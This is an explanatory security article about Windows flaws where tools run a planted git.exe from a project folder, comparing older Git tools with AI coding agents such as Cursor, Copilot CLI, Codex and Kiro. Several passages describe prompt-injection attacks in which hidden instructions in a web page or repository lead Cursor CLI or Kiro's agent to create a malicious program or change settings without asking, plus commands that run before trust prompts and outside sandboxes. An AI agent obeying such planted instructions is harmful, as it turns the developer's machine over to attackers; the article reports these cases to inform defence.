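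That is a clear improvement on how Cursor handled Mindgard's report, but in October an attacker had already reached Cursor's systems and customers, and few companies could stay quiet about that. The forum customer had asked for a dependable, routine notice whenever Cursor fixes a flaw, even if no one has used it in an attack.

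## Have other coding tools had the same weakness?

Yes, at least five older Git tools had the same weakness, and their makers released a fix each time. In 2026 the security company Cymulate reported it in four AI coding tools, including Cursor's command-line agent. By early June, none had a fix.

### Git Credential Manager Core and other Git tools

The closest precedent is CVE-2020-26233, a flaw in Git Credential Manager Core, Microsoft's login tool for Git. Some repositories contain other repositories, which Git can download in a second step. During that step on Windows, the login tool called Git to read some settings. If the outer repository had a git.exe at its top level, the tool ran that file instead of the real Git. MITRE's *CVE-2020-26233*, the official record from December 2020, gives the flaw a severity of 7.3 and lists version 2.0.289 as the fix. Developers could get the fixed version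 by updating Git for Windows, which included it.

This flaw was worse than Cursor's in one respect, because the planted program ran during the download. It could have run on the bakery developer's laptop before she opened the calendar's folder. But the attack worked only if the victim also downloaded the inner repositories, which many projects don't have, while Cursor's flaw only required the victim to open the folder.

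Vitor Fernandes found the flaw and made Blaze Information Security's Calculator demonstration. According to Blaze's *Attack of the clones 2*, GitHub had already added a safer search to its command-line tool after an earlier report. Fernandes got around the safer search because GitHub's tool used Microsoft's login tool for part of the work, and that tool still searched the old way.

The earlier report concerned Git LFS, an add-on for storing large files. Blaze Infosec's *Attack of the clones* explains that its programmers had assumed Windows would check its list of program folders before the current folder. Dawid Golunski, an independent researcher, had apparently found the same flaw a few days before Blaze did. Golunski got the CVE number, and Fernandes collected the bounty from GitHub. Help Net Security's *Git LFS vulnerability allows attackers to compromise targets’ Windows systems (CVE-2020-27955)*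 reports that the flaw also affected users of GitHub Desktop, several other Git programs and VS Code, because many programs install Git LFS. Garraghan may be right that VS Code doesn't look for Git in this way, but Git LFS once exposed VS Code users to the same kind of attack.

GitHub's *GHSA-cx3w-xqmc-84g5* attributes a second Git LFS flaw to an "incomplete fix" for the first and lists version 2.13.2 as the repair.

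Mindgard's follow-up post lists three more tools, and public records confirm all of them. Git GUI and gitk are graphical programs that come with Git for Windows. Git GUI's programming language always includes the current folder when it searches for a program on Windows. NVD's *CVE-2022-41953 Detail*, from January 2023, names the version that fixed Git GUI, and MITRE's *gitk can inadvertently call executables in the worktree* (2023) does the same for gitk a month later. In July 2025, five months before Mindgard first wrote to Cursor, Git GUI needed another fix for the same weakness, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-46334* (2025) shows.

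The last tool on the list is GitPython, which lets Python programs use Git. Its advisory came out in August 2023, before a fix existed, "so the community is aware of it, and a fix can be provided," according to GCVE's *GitPython untrusted search path on Windows systems leading to arbitrary code execution* (2023). So there was a precedent for publishing this type of flaw without a fix, although the project itself issued the GitPython advisory. Version 3.1.33 fixed the flaw, but NVD's *CVE-2023-40590 Detail* states that no fix is available for Windows users, so Cursor's is not the only flaw of this kind with a misleading public record.

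The scores for these flaws vary widely. GitPython's CVSS ratings give a score of 7.8 because the scorer treated the attack as local. The ratings in Vulners' *GHSA-4G4P-42WC-9F3M*, a copy of the first Git LFS advisory, give 9.8 because they assume that the attack needs no action by the victim. Vulners also lists an EPSS estimate of 0.94 for Git LFS, compared with 0.006 for Cursor. Much of that gap probably reflects the number of programs that included Git LFS and the years that attackers had to study the flaw, so Cursor's low estimate is weak evidence of how useful this kind of attack can be.

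Mindgard argued that this history had "already answered the question of ownership," meaning that the vendor has to fix the problem. The precedents support that view, since in every case the makers changed their software instead of leaving users to inspect each repository. But Mindgard overstated the pattern when it said the industry had "consistently" responded with CVEs and updates. Its list contains only cases that ended in a fix, and the month before, Cymulate had published four that had not.

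### Cymulate's findings in four AI coding tools

*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes Cymulate's reports on GitHub Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex desktop app and Cursor CLI. A CLI, or command-line interface, is a tool that people use by typing in a terminal. On Windows, all four tools could run a planted program from the project folder. Cymulate sells software that simulates attacks, and its post advertises tests for these flaws, so it had a commercial interest much like Mindgard's. The vendors' answers below come from Cymulate's account.

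| Tool | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's answer | Status on June 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | February 11 | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to "low" | No fix and no date for one |
| Gemini CLI | Early January | Accepted the report as valid | No fix and no date for one |
| Codex desktop app | Early March | Closed it as "Not Applicable" | Attack still worked |
| Cursor CLI | February 10 | Closed it as "Informative" | Attack still worked |

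These are Cymulate's latest results, and The Hacker News relied on them in July. All four products change often, so any of them may have been fixed since then. Cursor's August announcement covered the editor but did not mention the command-line agent. Until a vendor names a fixed version, it is safest to assume that its tool is still vulnerable.

Several engineers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reviewed Cymulate's report on Copilot CLI before sending Cymulate to GitHub's bounty program. GitHub confirmed the flaw, but told Cymulate that "the behavior may not be changed immediately" and closed the report as resolved. GitHub does not publish reports that it rates as low severity, so its customers would not have heard about the flaw from GitHub. Yet the planted program ran before Copilot CLI asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the question could not prevent this attack.

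OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who could replace git.exe remotely must already have access to the computer. That is true of the Git a developer installed herself, but in the attack Cymulate reported, the bakery developer's own Git would stay in place and the attacker's copy would arrive with the calendar. Cymulate explained the difference, and OpenAI reviewed the objection but kept its decision.

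In Cursor CLI, hidden instructions in text that the agent read could also lead it to create the malicious program itself, without asking the user, and the tool would later run that program. Cursor replied that findings requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector," but didn't address the report's explanation of how the program would get there. Kalendarov and colleagues sent a rebuttal and received no answer.

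Cursor closed this report on February 18, two days after Mindgard's first unanswered request for an update. Someone was therefore making decisions about planted programs in Cursor's products while Mindgard waited, which fits the theory that Cursor had also rejected Mindgard's report without telling the firm.

### Amazon's Kiro had a different flaw

By June, Cymulate's research had led to one fix, in Amazon's AI code editor Kiro, but for a different flaw. Kiro's agent could change some project settings without asking the user. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or repository that the agent would read, and have it change the settings so that Kiro ran a command the next time the user opened the project. The attack needed no planted program and was not limited to Windows.

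Amazon's cloud division, AWS, fixed the flaw in Kiro 0.11, which requires the user's approval before the agent changes sensitive files. AWS assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-10591, with a severity of 8.8, and credited Cymulate. Kiro had already prompted users to confirm that they trusted a folder, but only once, and the malicious instructions could arrive later.

Kiro's fix therefore isn't evidence that a vendor had repaired the unsafe search for Git. It does show that Amazon accepted responsibility for an attack that began with a malicious repository or web page. Cursor generally treated such attacks as the customer's responsibility under its shared responsibility model.

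### Two later flaws in Cursor

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that the July flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, found by Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security, was in a safety feature. The feature gives the agent a separate copy of the project so that it can't disturb the developer's own files. While preparing that copy, the agent ran a command supplied by the repository.

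This flaw had a different cause from the one Mindgard reported, so a safer way of finding Git would not have prevented it. Cursor's editor ran the wrong program in place of Git. Its command-line agent was designed to run whatever setup command the project supplied, but it did so before the trust prompt. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on.

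Cursor had fixed a similar problem in 2025 and released the new feature five months later with the same weakness. Cursor's July fix left the sandbox problem in place, according to Manifold. Mascellino noted that Cursor's July changelog does not list the fixed build, so customers who read the release notes could have missed it.

Manifold's September findings covered eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, including Cursor's. These agents ran the real Git in the background to check the state of a project. Git reads settings stored with each repository, and some of them can make it run another program. The agents did not block such settings first, so a malicious repository could make Git run a command chosen by an attacker.

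An ordinary clone does not copy those settings, so the victim has to receive the whole project as files, for example in a shared archive or on a USB stick. This makes the attack harder to spread than Mindgard's, though it isn't limited to Windows.

By September 1, Cursor and an open-source agent called goose had fixes, and Anthropic had fixed one of two flaws in its agent, Claude Code. The other Claude Code flaw still worked when Manifold retested it, as did the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build, according to The Hacker News. This Grok Build was a separate product from Cursor, which took the same name in December.

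### Do the vendors disagree about the facts?

In the published accounts of these reports, no vendor denies that its tool would run the attacker's program. GitHub and Google accepted Cymulate's findings as valid, and HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's. OpenAI came closest to disputing the facts, but it responded to a scenario different from the one in the report.

Vendors disagree about whether a malicious file in a project folder means that the computer is already compromised. If it does, the editor or agent that runs the file adds little harm, and closing the report is reasonable. GitHub and Google did not take that view, but OpenAI and Cursor did, even though developers download strangers' folders in order to inspect them.

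Some companies have also judged this kind of flaw differently over time. In 2020 GitHub rated the flaw in Microsoft's login tool "high," but six years later it rated the one in Copilot CLI "low." The difference may be justified, because the older flaw took effect during a download, whereas a Copilot CLI user had to start the tool inside the malicious folder. But Cymulate's account gives no explanation from GitHub, and "low" seems wrong for a flaw that lets a program run before the trust question.

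OpenAI's answers are harder to reconcile. On the day of Manifold's September disclosure, OpenAI published three CVEs for flaws of the same type in Codex, crediting three unrelated research groups. According to one record, the attacker's program "runs outside Codex's command sandbox and without a user-approval prompt." In March, Cymulate had reported that the planted git.exe also ran outside the sandbox and without a prompt, and OpenAI closed that report the same month as "Not Applicable." The two flaws have different causes but would harm a user in much the same way.

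Anthropic has been more explicit about what it counts as a vulnerability. Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, sent it a report about what Claude Code does after a user agrees to trust a folder. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to resist. It considers agreeing to trust a folder to be consent to everything in the project's configuration. Claude Code does at least ask the user, though critics can object that few users know what they are agreeing to. By Anthropic's reasoning, Cursor's Git flaw would count as a vulnerability, because Cursor never asked the user under its default settings.

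The best support for Cursor's position comes from Git's maintainers. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, showed that some terminal programs that use Git could run commands from a malicious repository. After talking to the maintainers, it concluded that Git would always have some potentially dangerous features and that users' expectations had to change. That answer is reasonable for features that Git offers on purpose and some projects need, but less so for a planted git.exe. Almost nobody wants an editor to run a stranger's copy of Git, and the makers of the older tools removed the behavior without taking away anything useful.

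### Is AI the cause?

The weakness that Mindgard found also existed in Git LFS, Git Credential Manager Core and the other older tools, which had no AI features, so AI did not cause it. Manifold reached a similar conclusion about its September findings: "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." It blamed the ordinary programs that an agent starts in the background when it opens a project.

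Cymulate's findings on Cursor CLI and Kiro are different because the AI agent carried out part of the attack. It read a web page and followed instructions in the text to create a program or change a project's settings, which a conventional editor does not do. AI gave attackers a new way into those two products, although they still needed an older weakness or feature to run the result.

Mindgard argued that AI also makes these flaws more dangerous because AI companies ask for "unprecedented levels of access" to code, terminals and secrets. This is plausible but easy to overstate, because a planted program has the developer's own rights whether an AI editor or a 2020 login tool started it. AI tools add to the danger if they lead developers to keep more passwords and cloud tokens on their laptops, or if an agent downloads projects that they would never have chosen themselves. None of the companies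 that reported these flaws measured either effect.

Mindgard also suggested that AI companies are adding features faster than they can secure them. Cursor repeated a weakness within five months of fixing it. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running Git before the user had approved a folder, but Manifold found the same behavior in a version released the following June. Older projects made similar mistakes at a slower pace. Git LFS needed a second fix, and Git GUI had the same weakness again two and a half years after its first fix. VS Code and the JetBrains editors also had to fix ways around their trust prompts in versions from 2021.

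The older Git tools and the AI tools differ most clearly in how their makers responded. The makers of the older tools treated a planted program as a flaw in their own software and fixed it, sometimes after more than one attempt. By June 2026, two of the four AI vendors that Cymulate contacted had rejected the report, and the other two had accepted it but not released a fix. Four products are too few to show that AI companies in general are worse at handling such reports, especially since Microsoft and GitHub are in both groups.
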